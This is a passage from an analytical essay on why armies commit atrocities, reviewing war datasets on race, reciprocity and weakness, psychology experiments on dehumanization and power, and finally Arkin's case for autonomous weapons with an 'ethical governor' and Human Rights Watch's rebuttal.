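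Americans were less prejudiced against Germans than against the Japanese, but they still treated many of the Germans who surrendered in 1945 badly. They held more than a million in open enclosures by the Rhine, with very little food, no shelter and no Red Cross visits. Kovner estimates that about 32,000 died there in three months, though other estimates are much lower. Food shortages across Germany explain some of the hunger. But the Americans also denied these men prisoner-of-war status, at a time when Germany no longer held any American prisoners and could not retaliate.

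## What comparisons across all wars show

A single case can show that a threat restrained one army, or that helpless people died without anyone hating them, but not how often such things happen. To find out, political scientists have coded large numbers of wars in the same way. Each row in their datasets usually covers one state in one war, or one state's conduct towards one enemy. They record what the state did to civilians or prisoners, along with possible causes such as its war aims, its form of government, and whether the enemy differed from it in race or religion. Regression, the usual statistical method, estimates how the outcome varies with one cause when the others stay the same. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

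In principle, regression can separate the effects of contempt and weakness even though the two usually occur together. But this requires a good measure of each and a fair number of wars in which one occurred without the other.

### Strategy and ethnic difference

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied wars between recognized states from 1816 to 2003. His yes-or-no outcome was whether a state adopted a strategy of killing noncombatants, or tried to. Two causes stood out, desperation in a long war and the wish to annex territory, both of which he also considered for the South African War. He illustrated the first with Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. Neither weakness nor racial contempt explains the blockade well, because Germany was one of the strongest states in the world and few people in Britain had thought of Germans as a lower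 race.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. It measured strategy by the percentage of the war in which a side used it, which was about 70 per cent for the Boers' guerrilla warfare in the South African War. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in wars against guerrillas, in long wars and in wars for expansive aims. The study found no evidence that ethnic or religious differences between the two sides mattered, even when race and religion were tested separately. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer civilians, even when the enemy had signed too.

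This is weaker evidence against contempt as a cause than it first appears. Menger found that colonial officers chose terror partly because of their beliefs about other races. If contempt causes atrocities by leading an army to choose a brutal strategy, holding strategy constant hides much of its effect.

The same problem applies to weakness. Valentino and colleagues accounted for relative strength by comparing the two sides' forces and military spending, adjusting for distance. But weak peoples often fight as guerrillas, so holding the type of fighting constant leaves out one of the main ways weakness could lead to atrocities.

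The two studies also differ in that Downes dropped states he judged unable to kill enemy civilians, while Valentino and colleagues kept them. When such states are kept, one that cannot reach the enemy's towns looks just as restrained in the data as one that chose to spare them.

### Reciprocity between pairs of states

Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, looked for reciprocity directly. Each row of their dataset describes how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as prisoners or civilians, so we can compare Japan's conduct towards the United States with American conduct towards Japan. They found that the two sides' conduct tended to match, and that it matched more closely under treaty law, which made clearer what counted as a violation.

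Morrow later wrote a book based on these data, covering wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book, reports that states were more likely to hold back when both had ratified the relevant treaty. But if one side did violate it, the other was also more likely to respond with a violation of its own. The review also notes that almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so an enemy can no longer infer much about a state's intentions from ratification.

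Valentino and colleagues found no such benefit from ratification, probably because they counted only civilian deaths. In draft chapters circulated for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a law seminar at New York University, Morrow judged that states had generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons but that limits on targeting civilians had generally failed.

Morrow and Jo also found that states were more likely to reciprocate violations by individuals than violations that were state policy. In the American Civil War, by contrast, the Union changed Confederate policy but could not stop Confederate soldiers from killing prisoners in battle. Both can be true because the statistics measure reciprocity by how closely the two sides' conduct matches, and two armies that both shoot prisoners match as well as two that both spare them. A soldier who has heard that the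 enemy kills prisoners can take revenge on the next man who surrenders to him, so measured reciprocity may be strong precisely where it protects nobody. Some of the matching may also have nothing to do with retaliation, since both sides fight on the same ground and may hate each other equally.

Coding one issue at a time can also miss retaliation that crosses from one issue to another. Morrow's draft opens with the Japanese city of Fukuoka, where American aircraft destroyed more than a fifth of the buildings in June 1945. On 15 August, after hearing the Emperor announce the surrender, a group of officers there beheaded 17 captured American airmen. A Japanese law of 1942 had made air raids on Japan punishable by death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led the group, later testified that the killings were meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. By then the killings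 could not deter anyone, and the Americans were about to occupy the country.

### Europeans against non-Europeans

Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, argued that earlier analyses by Downes, by Valentino and colleagues, and by Morrow had all left out the kind of identity most likely to matter. Because the laws of war began in Europe, they added a variable to the data from all three analyses for whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. Civilian targeting was significantly more likely in such pairs than in others, and so were violations of the laws of war in general.

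This is consistent with the finding that ethnic and religious differences have no overall effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that states target civilians in 60 per cent of wars between Europeans and non-Europeans, 20 per cent of wars between other ethnically different states, and 40 per cent of wars between similar states. If the first two groups are the same size, their combined rate is 40 per cent, the same as for similar states. A researcher who compared only different and similar states would find no effect, even though civilians were targeted much more often in wars between Europeans and non-Europeans.

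Fazal and Greene's result held in three datasets, but these cover many of the same wars, so they support it less than three independent datasets would. Researchers who try enough definitions of identity will also eventually find one that is significant by chance, although Fazal and Greene had a good historical reason for choosing theirs.

### The wars that the datasets leave out

A more basic problem with all these studies is that their data omit most colonial campaigns. The Correlates of War project, the standard source for lists of wars, separates wars between recognized states from civil wars and from "extra-state" wars, in which a state fights a non-state opponent outside its own borders. Scholars have studied interstate wars intensively and mostly ignored extra-state wars. The Boers, who had recognized republics, appear in the data of Valentino and colleagues, but the Herero and the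 Nama had no recognized state, so their wars do not belong in a list of interstate wars.

Through most of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a non-European people needed considerable strength or good luck to keep a recognized state. The interstate data therefore leave out many of the peoples who were both weakest and most despised, and include unusually strong non-European powers such as Japan. Leaving out these extreme cases makes it harder to detect the effect of either powerlessness or contempt.

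MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023) filled much of the gap with 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, coded from roughly 600 sources in six languages. The table compares these cases with the interstate wars coded by Downes, Morrow and others.

| | Colonial wars | Interstate wars |
|---|---|---|
| States that targeted civilians | 76% | 31% |
| States that killed at least 50,000 civilians within five years | 12% | 6% |
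| Wars in which the two sides differed in race | 89% | 57% |
| Use of inhumane weapons, from 1 (none reported) to 4 (frequent) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Burning villages was the most common method in the colonial wars, occurring in 72 per cent of cases. The last row shows that armies did not use forbidden weapons most freely in these wars, which is surprising because their opponents had none. Perhaps colonial armies seldom needed them because burning and starvation worked so well.

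The 76 per cent figure depends heavily on which histories the coder reads. Downes had put the share at 29 per cent, using 84 extra-state cases. MacDonald attributes the difference to his larger sample and to recent research on abuses in wars that historians once thought restrained, such as Britain's suppression of the Arab revolt of 1936.

His data also have a selection problem, because a conflict must cause at least 1,000 deaths to count as a war. His appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, notes that a long conflict between settlers and the Kalkadoon people of Queensland comes close to that number mainly if one counts the victims of a massacre. Including a war because of its massacre and then finding that it contained one is circular. This circularity does not seem to have distorted the total much, since he coded civilian targeting in 14 of the 18 wars he added to existing lists,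 about the same proportion as in the rest. But no list of wars includes the weak peoples whom stronger states left alone or who submitted without fighting.

### How much race mattered within colonial wars

Almost all opponents in colonial wars were weaker than the colonial power, so comparing these wars with one another holds power roughly constant. MacDonald estimates that a colonial power would target civilians in 79 per cent of wars against opponents of a different race and in 33 per cent of wars against opponents of its own race. These estimates are for a conventional war of conquest by a non-democratic state that ruled the colony through local intermediaries. If an opponent of a different race fought as guerrillas instead, the estimate rises to 97 per cent.

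Race and guerrilla fighting have nearly equal effects on the odds of targeting (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). MacDonald's regression coefficient for race is 1.997, which multiplies the odds by e^1.997, or about 7.4. For guerrilla war it is 2.055, which multiplies them by about 7.8. The gap in percentage points is much larger for race, at 46 against 18, mostly because the guerrilla comparison starts from a higher base and has little room to rise.

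The estimate for race is also fragile. Only 21 of the 193 cases involved opponents of the same race. According to *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, 82 per cent of those wars took place in settler colonies, where colonial powers targeted civilians 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent elsewhere. The overall rate against opponents of the same race was therefore

0.82 × 88 + 0.18 × 50 ≈ 81 per cent.

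Since the rate for all the wars together was 76 per cent, the rate against opponents of a different race must have been about 75 per cent. So before any statistical adjustment, colonial powers targeted people of their own race slightly more often.

The effect of race becomes significant only when MacDonald controls for other conditions, above all whether settlers were present and whether the war was a conquest or the suppression of a rebellion. Settler colonies and rebellions both saw more targeting of civilians, and most opponents of the same race were rebels in settler colonies, so there is a case for adjusting. But MacDonald expects settlers to make a war more brutal because they want indigenous people's land and labour and care strongly about racial rank. That reasoning does not clearly apply to Spain's wars against the revolutionaries of Latin America or Britain's war against the Boers,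 where many of the settlers were the enemy. If the presence of settlers gives no reason to expect more harm to civilians in those wars, the low adjusted estimate for opponents of the same race loses much of its support.

The figure of 33 per cent also rests on very few cases. It applies to wars of conquest against people of the conqueror's own race, and MacDonald's percentages imply that there were only three of these. The margins of error are therefore wide enough to overlap, reaching up to 69 per cent for opponents of the same race and down to 63 per cent for the others.

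### Contempt, law or power

Even if the European variable reflects something real, it could stand for contempt, for a legal order that protected European enemies and often excluded others, or for a difference in power that the datasets measure badly.

The best evidence for contempt is what officials said when they chose how to treat peoples who were about equally weak. During the Cyprus emergency, which began in 1954, British officials considered collective punishment but decided it was wrong to use "such a tribal method against a more developed people", even though the Greek Cypriot rebels could do little to Britain. In the South African War, the Cabinet forbade "dum-dum" bullets, which expand on impact and cause worse wounds, and the army charged three officers with murdering Boer prisoners and civilians. When Zulus in Natal rebelled in 1906, colonial forces used such bullets without anyone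 objecting and killed Africans who had surrendered. About 24 whites and perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 Africans died.

Other differences complicate these comparisons. The Boers had rifles and could have used expanding bullets themselves, and local militias did much of the killing in Natal. MacDonald also cites the first war between Britain and the Transvaal Boers, in 1880–81, as an example of restraint towards white opponents. But the Cabinet restored the Boers' independence because it feared a wider war across South Africa, so its restraint looks more like fear of consequences than racial sympathy.

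Two wars of the East India Company, which then governed much of India for Britain, further complicate the role of race, because both opponents were non-European. In the conventional war of 1845–46 against the Sikhs, British officers praised their opponents' courage, exchanged prisoners with them and did not systematically burn their villages. In 1855 the Santals of Bengal rebelled and fought as guerrillas. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, wrote that they had "ceased to deserve mercy", and the Company's forces destroyed their villages. MacDonald attributes the difference to how the two peoples fought, but the Sikhs also had a powerful army, which may be why they could fight in the open and why the British respected them.

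The legal explanation is closest to Fazal and Greene's starting point. The Lieber Institute's *Conceptualizing Civilians* explains that non-Europeans who resisted colonial rule could not be sure of civilian status. Dutch hardliners in Aceh, in the Indonesian archipelago, insisted in the 1890s that international law applied only to "European situations". On this account, a soldier might think the rules did not cover his enemies without feeling any special contempt for them.

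But exclusion from the treaties was not complete, and atrocities happened without it. Szabla (2023) shows that the British government confirmed that the Geneva Convention applied to its war against the Mahdists in Sudan, yet British forces killed wounded Mahdists or allowed others to do so. Fazal and Greene's result also comes from wars between recognized states, and some of these states had joined the same treaties as their European enemies. Ethiopia, for example, had joined the Geneva Protocol. Formal exclusion cannot explain what happened in these cases. An informal belief that the treaties did not really protect such people might, but that belief is hard to tell apart from contempt.

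The third explanation, unmeasured weakness, is the hardest to rule out. In an invented example of 100 wars, weakness is the only cause of civilian targeting. States target the civilians of weak opponents 60 per cent of the time and those of strong opponents 20 per cent, whether or not the opponent is European.

| Opponent (invented figures) | Weak | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European | 24 of 40 wars (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
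| European | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The last column shows a gap of 24 percentage points between non-European and European opponents, although identity had no effect. A researcher who knew which opponents were weak could compare within the first two columns, where the gap disappears. But suppose the researcher's measure of strength is wrong in one war out of five. The opponents recorded as weak would then be 34 non-Europeans, 32 of them truly weak, and 16 Europeans, only 8 of them truly weak. States would have targeted about 58 per cent of these non-Europeans and 40 per cent of these Europeans. The gap among opponents recorded as strong would be just as large. Controlling for strength with this measure would therefore reduce the false effect of identity only from 24 points to about 18.

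Conversely, if contempt were the real cause and researchers measured it badly, weakness would appear to matter even though it did not.

Errors of this size are quite likely, because datasets measure strength mainly by troops and military spending, which are a poor guide to the power to retaliate for a particular violation. China, for example, had a very large army in 1937 but no poison gas. MacDonald measures capability as the colonial power's share of the world's military strength. By this measure, stronger colonial powers targeted civilians slightly less, which is the opposite of what the powerlessness explanation predicts. But the result is statistically weak, and the measure does not account for the opponent's strength.

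### What survey experiments add

Past wars rarely show whether anyone held back because of what the enemy did. Researchers can at least test for this effect on public opinion by describing a conflict to people, varying one detail at random and comparing their answers. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, used this design in two American surveys because the influence of law on public beliefs is hard to isolate in other ways.

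In *How Reciprocity and International Humanitarian Law affect American Opinion*, Chu (2019) tested whether Americans who learned about the law would oppose abusing prisoners of war regardless of what the enemy did. Their answers depended on the enemy's behaviour, and Chu concluded that they understood the law as a conditional commitment. An earlier experiment, Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same.

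These respondents were safe at home and had no reason to fear capture, so their wish for reciprocity may have been a judgement about fairness, with little thought of what the enemy could do in return. A weak enemy can earn protection by keeping the rules if the public wants restraint towards anyone who keeps them, but not if the public wants restraint only because its own soldiers might otherwise suffer. An experiment could separate these motives by varying the enemy's strength as well as its conduct.

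Surveys of this kind may also change the opinions they measure. *Breaking Bad?* reports that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations. Telling them about earlier survey results could increase their support for such crimes.

Recent studies have examined race more directly, but mostly how it affects opinion about going to war or helping others, not how it affects the treatment of enemies. According to a reply by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans' reluctance to fight democracies is really about race, because people who are told that a country is a democracy make assumptions about the race of its people.

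*More Equal than Others*, a 2026 preprint, bears more directly on who will protect the weak. It used AI-generated images to vary the apparent race of an imaginary country under invasion. White Americans supported the victims less when the country looked mainly Arab or Asian, but not when it looked mainly Black. In a second experiment, which varied the identities of both invader and invaded, people generally favoured the country under attack, but a difference of race or religion could weaken or cancel that support. Race also biased people's estimates of the country's strength, and soldiers and their leaders may misjudge an enemy in the same way.

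## What experiments show about dehumanization, power and violence

Datasets of wars record whether two peoples differed in race, which is a poor guide to what each thought of the other, but psychologists can ask people directly. They study contempt mostly as *dehumanization*, which means seeing or describing people as less than fully human. They usually measure it by asking people either how well the members of a group can plan, suffer or love, or openly how human they think the group is. Researchers using these two measures have reached conflicting conclusions about the role of dehumanization in violence.

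All of this research measures attitudes, not killing. The participants are mostly civilians answering questions online about what they approve of or what they would do in an imaginary case. Conduct can differ from attitude, as when the Confederates began to treat free black prisoners better while still despising them.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

According to the usual theory, sympathy and obligation towards other human beings hold people back from violence, and dehumanizing the victims removes those feelings. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argued in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* that this theory explains instrumental violence, such as harm done for money, but not moral violence, such as punishment. Someone who wants to punish a murderer needs him to have chosen his crime, to feel the punishment and to understand the reason for it.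 Punishing him would be pointless if he had no more of a mind than an insect.

They defined dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to perceive another person's mind. Participants rated victims from 1 to 5 on their ability to form intentions, feel pain, feel love and compassion, and feel anger and hatred. They included hatred so that a low score would not simply reflect a low opinion of the victim.

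In experiment 1, 187 Americans each answered questions about one of the two kinds of violence. Some said how much they approved of buying goods made in sweatshops and of experimenting on animals. The less humanity they saw in the workers and animals, the more they approved (r = −0.39). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, here about 15 per cent. The other participants said how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. Their approval was unrelated to how much humanity they saw in the victims (r = −0.01).

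The first of these figures combines workers with laboratory animals, and a person who thinks that mice feel little is not denying anyone's humanity. Experiment 2 avoided this problem by asking 101 people only about military drone strikes. Some were asked about strikes that killed innocent Iraqi civilians, and those who saw less humanity in the civilians again tended to approve more (r = −0.34). Others were asked about strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists, and there the relation was not significant (r = 0.11). But only about fifty people answered each version, so the true correlation for terrorists could easily be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.38, and dehumanization might still have had a modest effect.

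In Experiment 3, Rai and colleagues tested cause and effect by asking 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, and others imagined doing it to punish the man for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. In each group, some read only that the stranger was a man. The rest read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair and brown eyes who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table gives their average willingness to harm him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

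| Reason for the harm | "A man" | John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 | 0.74 |
| His immoral behaviour | 4.04 | 4.13 | −0.09 |

The difference for money was statistically significant and the difference for immoral behaviour was not. But the paper's title makes a claim about the contrast between the two rows, an interaction of 0.83 points with a p-value of 0.086. If the description mattered equally in both cases, chance would produce a contrast at least this large about nine times in a hundred, and psychologists usually require fewer than five. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a less humanizing description makes people more willing to harm someone for gain, but only suggestive evidence that punishment is different. Reading about John may also have aroused sympathy simply because he was easier to picture.

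Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one finding from each of 26 published papers, and 14 of the findings held up. For the paper on dehumanization, they recruited 855 new participants, compared with 182 in the original sample. Those 182 are about half of the 363 people in experiment 3, so the replication evidently repeated the comparison between the two descriptions when the motive was money. FORRT's catalogue entry, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists the replication as successful. The effect for money has now been tested on more than a thousand people, but this replication did not test the punishment condition or the interaction.

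Experiment 5 separately supports the idea that punishment requires a mind. Its 362 participants thought about a sleeping stranger, who seemed to have less of a mind than usual because he was asleep. Those who imagined pricking his finger as a punishment for being evil gave him a higher humanity score (3.60) than those who only read that he was evil (2.98). Imagining the same pinprick for money made no significant difference. In the small model, denying that victims have minds would therefore lower m, the concern for them, while moral outrage would raise h, the value of the harm itself. Trotha's 1904 proclamation accused the Herero of murder and cowardice, which people don't accuse animals of.

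### The sceptics' case

Some scholars doubt that perpetrators usually dehumanize their victims. They include the psychologists Paul Bloom and Harriet Over, the philosopher Kate Manne, and Johannes Lang, who has studied violence in the Nazi camps. They point out that perpetrators humiliate their victims, put them through show trials and tell them why they deserve to suffer, none of which makes sense if the perpetrators see them as vermin. Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. Rodger knew that women could think, love and choose, and he was enraged that they had chosen other men.

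On this view, calling people rats or apes is usually an insult. It hurts because the victims are human and want others to treat them as human. *Falsifying the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (Over, 2020) suggests that such names may be one of many ways to present a group as low in status, threatening and all alike. Perpetrators also call their victims criminals and traitors, terms that apply only to humans.

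The sceptics also criticize the laboratory evidence for subtle dehumanization. Researchers often ask people which emotions a group feels, and count the group as dehumanized if people credit it with fewer emotions that seem unique to humans. In one experiment, people were kinder to a stranger who expressed disappointment, supposedly a uniquely human emotion, than to one who expressed anger, which animals share. But an angry stranger is also less pleasant to deal with, which could also explain the result. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* concludes that in close to 80 per cent of the findings it assessed, the results were confounded because the "human" emotions were also the more likeable ones.

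The same difficulty arises in research on punishment. An earlier study found that people who saw fewer human traits in criminals wanted harsher sentences for them. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reproduced this result but found that it was explained by how undesirable the traits were, not how human. These criticisms are convincing for the subtle measures of dehumanization. They matter less for Rai's list of mental capacities, which balances desirable ones such as love with undesirable ones such as hatred, and they do not settle what people mean when they openly rate a group as less than human.

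### Open dehumanization and dislike

The most common measure of blatant dehumanization is the Ascent of Man scale, which uses the familiar drawing of a four-legged ancestor turning into an upright human. People rate a group by placing it somewhere along the drawing. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, tested whether such ratings are just another way of expressing dislike.

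They began by combining 120 existing studies of 128,022 people. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with open dehumanization and at 0.16 with dislike, and the two attitudes correlated with each other at 0.40. From these figures we can work out roughly how much each attitude predicts when the other stays the same:

- dehumanization: (0.35 − 0.16 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.34
- dislike: (0.16 − 0.35 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.02

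The results are standardized coefficients (β). A β of 0.34 means that people one standard deviation higher in dehumanization are 0.34 standard deviations higher in support for violence. In Landry and colleagues' own model, β was 0.30 for dehumanization. For dislike it was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

Dislike may have predicted support for violence so poorly because most of the studies measured it badly. In 63 per cent of cases, researchers only asked something like how warm or cold people felt towards a group, and the answers correlated at just 0.09 with support for violence. Prejudiced attitudes, such as racism or homophobia, correlated at 0.33. If dislike had always correlated at 0.33 with support for violence, and still at 0.40 with dehumanization, the same formula would give about 0.26 for dehumanization and 0.23 for dislike, so the two would matter almost equally.

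Landry and colleagues recognized this weakness and ran new surveys with better measures of dislike, including hatred, disgust and the belief that the other group is immoral. They questioned 3,773 people. Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Indian Hindus and Muslims answered about each other, while Americans answered about Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. To measure support for extreme violence, the researchers asked Russians and Ukrainians, for example, whether their side should execute captured soldiers, and Israelis and Palestinians whether their side should kill everyone on the other side.

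Open dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples after controlling for dislike, with coefficients from 0.14 among Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians. This is much stronger evidence than the combined older studies, nearly all of which came from the United States, Britain and Germany. The Palestinian result deserves less weight because 83 per cent of those who began that survey dropped out.

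In every sample except the Palestinian one, researchers asked people who had rated a group at 70 or below out of 100 whether they meant it literally. Of these 1,180 people, 59 per cent said they literally believed the group was less than human, and 41 per cent said they were expressing some other attitude. Those who said they meant it literally scored 0.41 points higher on a 7-point scale of support for violence than others with similar levels of dehumanization and dislike. So the sceptics are right about a large minority of these answers. They could also argue that some people may have insisted they meant it literally because they were angry.

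The last study was an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about the invasion of Ukraine or revulsion at their orders, and the rest saw nothing. Those who saw the soldiers' remorse dehumanized Russian soldiers less, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against them was 0.59 points lower on a 7-point scale. Landry and colleagues used a statistical method called mediation analysis and found that the fall in dehumanization accounted for more of this difference than the fall in any kind of dislike.

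But the video changed several attitudes at once. A soldier who regrets an invasion seems more human, less guilty and less dangerous. The experiment shows that learning about his remorse reduced support for war crimes, but it is weaker evidence that a fall in dehumanization was the reason. Landry and colleagues accept that some other attitude might have been responsible.

### Two meanings of dehumanization

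Landry and colleagues point out that much of the dispute comes from using "dehumanization" for two things. Someone may believe that an enemy can plan, suffer and hate as well as anyone, yet lacks the decency that makes a person truly human. By Rai's measure, this person does not dehumanize the enemy, but he might still place the enemy among the apes on the Ascent of Man scale. Many Nazis, for example, accepted that Jews were biologically human but denied that they had the moral qualities of real human beings.

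Both teams asked Americans about Islamic terrorists, so we can compare the results. Rai's participants gave Islamic State terrorists an average humanity score of 4.45 out of 5, and these scores did not predict approval of killing the terrorists. In Landry's American survey, open dehumanization strongly predicted the wish to kill members of the three groups (β = 0.36), whichever group people were judging. Sample size may explain part of the difference, but the results are compatible. The wish to kill terrorists may be only weakly related to doubting that they have minds, but strongly related to regarding them as subhuman because of what they do.

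The remaining disagreement is about whether open dehumanization is anything more than extreme moral condemnation. *Denying Humanity* (Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, 2018), a brain-imaging study, found that judging how human a group is and judging how much one likes it involved different brain regions. This is evidence that ratings of humanity don't just measure dislike, but it is weaker evidence against the sceptics, who can say that condemning people as savages is also different from disliking them.

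Ginges argues in *The social psychology of extreme violence* that the two processes work together. Perpetrators usually describe their victims both as less than human, which reduces concern for them, and as a malevolent threat, which makes violence seem a duty. This fits the historical cases better than either theory alone, since governments that massacre people for land or security often also accuse them of crimes. When people openly rate how human a group is, their ratings therefore probably reflect both processes, so the strong link between these ratings and violence does not show how much harm indifference would cause without blame.

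### Contempt after the harm

Contempt may also follow from violence, because it is easier to live with having hurt people if you think they did not count for much. Rai's experiment 4 tested a mild version of this. Its 352 participants thought about a stranger, and some imagined pricking his finger with a pin for $10. Those who imagined this gave him an average humanity score of 3.91, compared with 4.46 from those who imagined no harm. Imagining the pinprick as a punishment for an evil stranger did not lower his score, and may have raised it slightly (3.98 against 3.78).

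The interaction here was very clear (p < 0.001). This is evidence that the prospect of harming someone for gain makes people see him as less human, and that the prospect of punishing him does not. The paper has weaker statistical evidence for the opposite direction, that seeing someone as less human makes people more willing to harm him for gain but not to punish him. If ten imaginary dollars can have this effect, the prospect of gaining a farm or a mine might have a much larger one, though nobody has shown that the effect grows with the reward.

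The sociologist Aliza Luft has argued, from research on the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust, that dehumanizing language sometimes comes after killing has begun, when it helps killers cope with guilt and makes further killing seem normal. Earlier experiments seemed to support this idea for whole nations. For example, when researchers reminded Serbs of their nation's responsibility for the genocide of Bosnian Muslims, the Serbs credited Bosnian Muslims with fewer uniquely human emotions. But some of these studies used small groups of students, and the key statistical tests were not always significant.

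*Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) reports three new studies that looked for the effect, each with 252 British participants. The researchers told some participants that British consumers were responsible for harm to the residents of Lagos from climate change, or for harm to workers in the clothing industry, and told others that companies were to blame. The first group felt more responsible but credited the victims with just as many human emotions. They thought that people who had suffered harm felt worse.

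This result does not directly contradict experiment 4. A British shopper contributes very little to the harm done to a distant clothing worker, while Rai's participants imagined taking money to hurt someone with their own hands. The two teams also used different measures of humanity. Personal profit may create the need for an excuse. If so, contempt would develop more readily among settlers and soldiers than among the public at home.

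### Contempt and power

Hume suspected that superior power alone tempts people into contempt, even before they do any harm. The psychologist David Kipnis tested something close to this in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972). He had business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Some could raise or cut the workers' pay and dismiss them, while others had only their title and their powers of persuasion. Kipnis had invented the workers, and their output was the same in both conditions. The students with real power still thought less of the workers' performance, took more of the credit for it, and were less interested in meeting them socially.

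In *Less Power = Less Human?*, Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013) randomly assigned people to stronger and weaker roles and found that those in the stronger role saw their weaker partners as less human. Because the roles were assigned at random, the result can't be explained by contemptuous people seeking power. Still, thinking less of a subordinate is very different from supporting his killing, and power in a laboratory lasts only about an hour. These experiments make Hume's suspicion plausible, but they don't show how much of the contempt in colonial wars came from domination.

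However, people can feel contempt without having superior power. *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) reports a survey of 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians from the West Bank, conducted in August 2014 during the war in Gaza. Both groups considered Israel the more powerful side. On the 100-point Ascent of Man scale, Israelis rated Palestinians about 40 points lower than their own people, and Palestinians rated Israelis about 37 points lower than theirs. On average, each side placed the other nearer to the four-legged ancestor than to the modern human. The samples did not represent either population exactly, but they were similar in education, sex and political leanings.

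People who thought their own side was more powerful dehumanized the other side more. The correlation was weak, at 0.14 among Israelis and 0.27 among Palestinians, so feelings of power accounted for about 2 and 7 per cent of the variation in dehumanization. Bruneau and Kteily suggest that each side's belief in the other's brutality explains why the weaker side dehumanized as much as the stronger.

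Landry's later survey fits this suggestion, since Ukrainians, whose country had been invaded, were far more likely than Russians to dehumanize the enemy. In the Ukrainian sample, 71 per cent rated Russians at 70 or below on the scale, while only 15 per cent of the Russian sample rated Ukrainians that low. *Apology and Its Acceptance* proposes that the weaker side's contempt may also differ in form, with people who have suffered serious harm seeing the stronger side as unfeeling machines, while the stronger side sees them as animals.

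Bruneau and Kteily also asked the Israelis how many Palestinian civilian deaths they would accept to save one wounded Israeli soldier. Half chose 1,000, the highest number allowed. Israelis who dehumanized Palestinians more accepted more deaths, but the link was weak (β = 0.12), and political conservatism predicted the answers better (β = 0.24). The two sides felt similar contempt for each other, but Palestinians did not have the military capacity to kill a thousand Israeli civilians, so Bruneau and Kteily asked them a different question, about letting four Israeli children die to save one Palestinian man. Dehumanization did not significantly predict the Palestinians' answers.

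## Whether an AI without hatred would treat people better or worse

A machine could fight without the anger, fear and contempt that soldiers bring to a war. The hopeful view is that such a machine would never do what Trotha did because he believed he was fighting a race war, or what Forrest's men did in fury at Fort Pillow. The most careful version of this argument is about weapons that choose their own targets under human command.

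### Arkin's case for robots that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might break the laws of war less often than people do, though he did not claim they would fight perfectly. He cited a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had mistreated noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

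Arkin argued that a robot has no anger to vent and, because it doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, can wait until it is sure of its target. His design included an "ethical governor", a program that would block any proposed attack that violated the laws of war. He also added a substitute for guilt, a number that would rise when the robot did more damage than predicted and would gradually shut down its weapons.

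Human Rights Watch replied in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that a machine without anger would lack compassion too. Soldiers sometimes hold back even when the law allows them to shoot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". No rule protected him, so a robot that followed the rules perfectly might have killed him. Human Rights Watch also warned that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without worrying that his troops would refuse.

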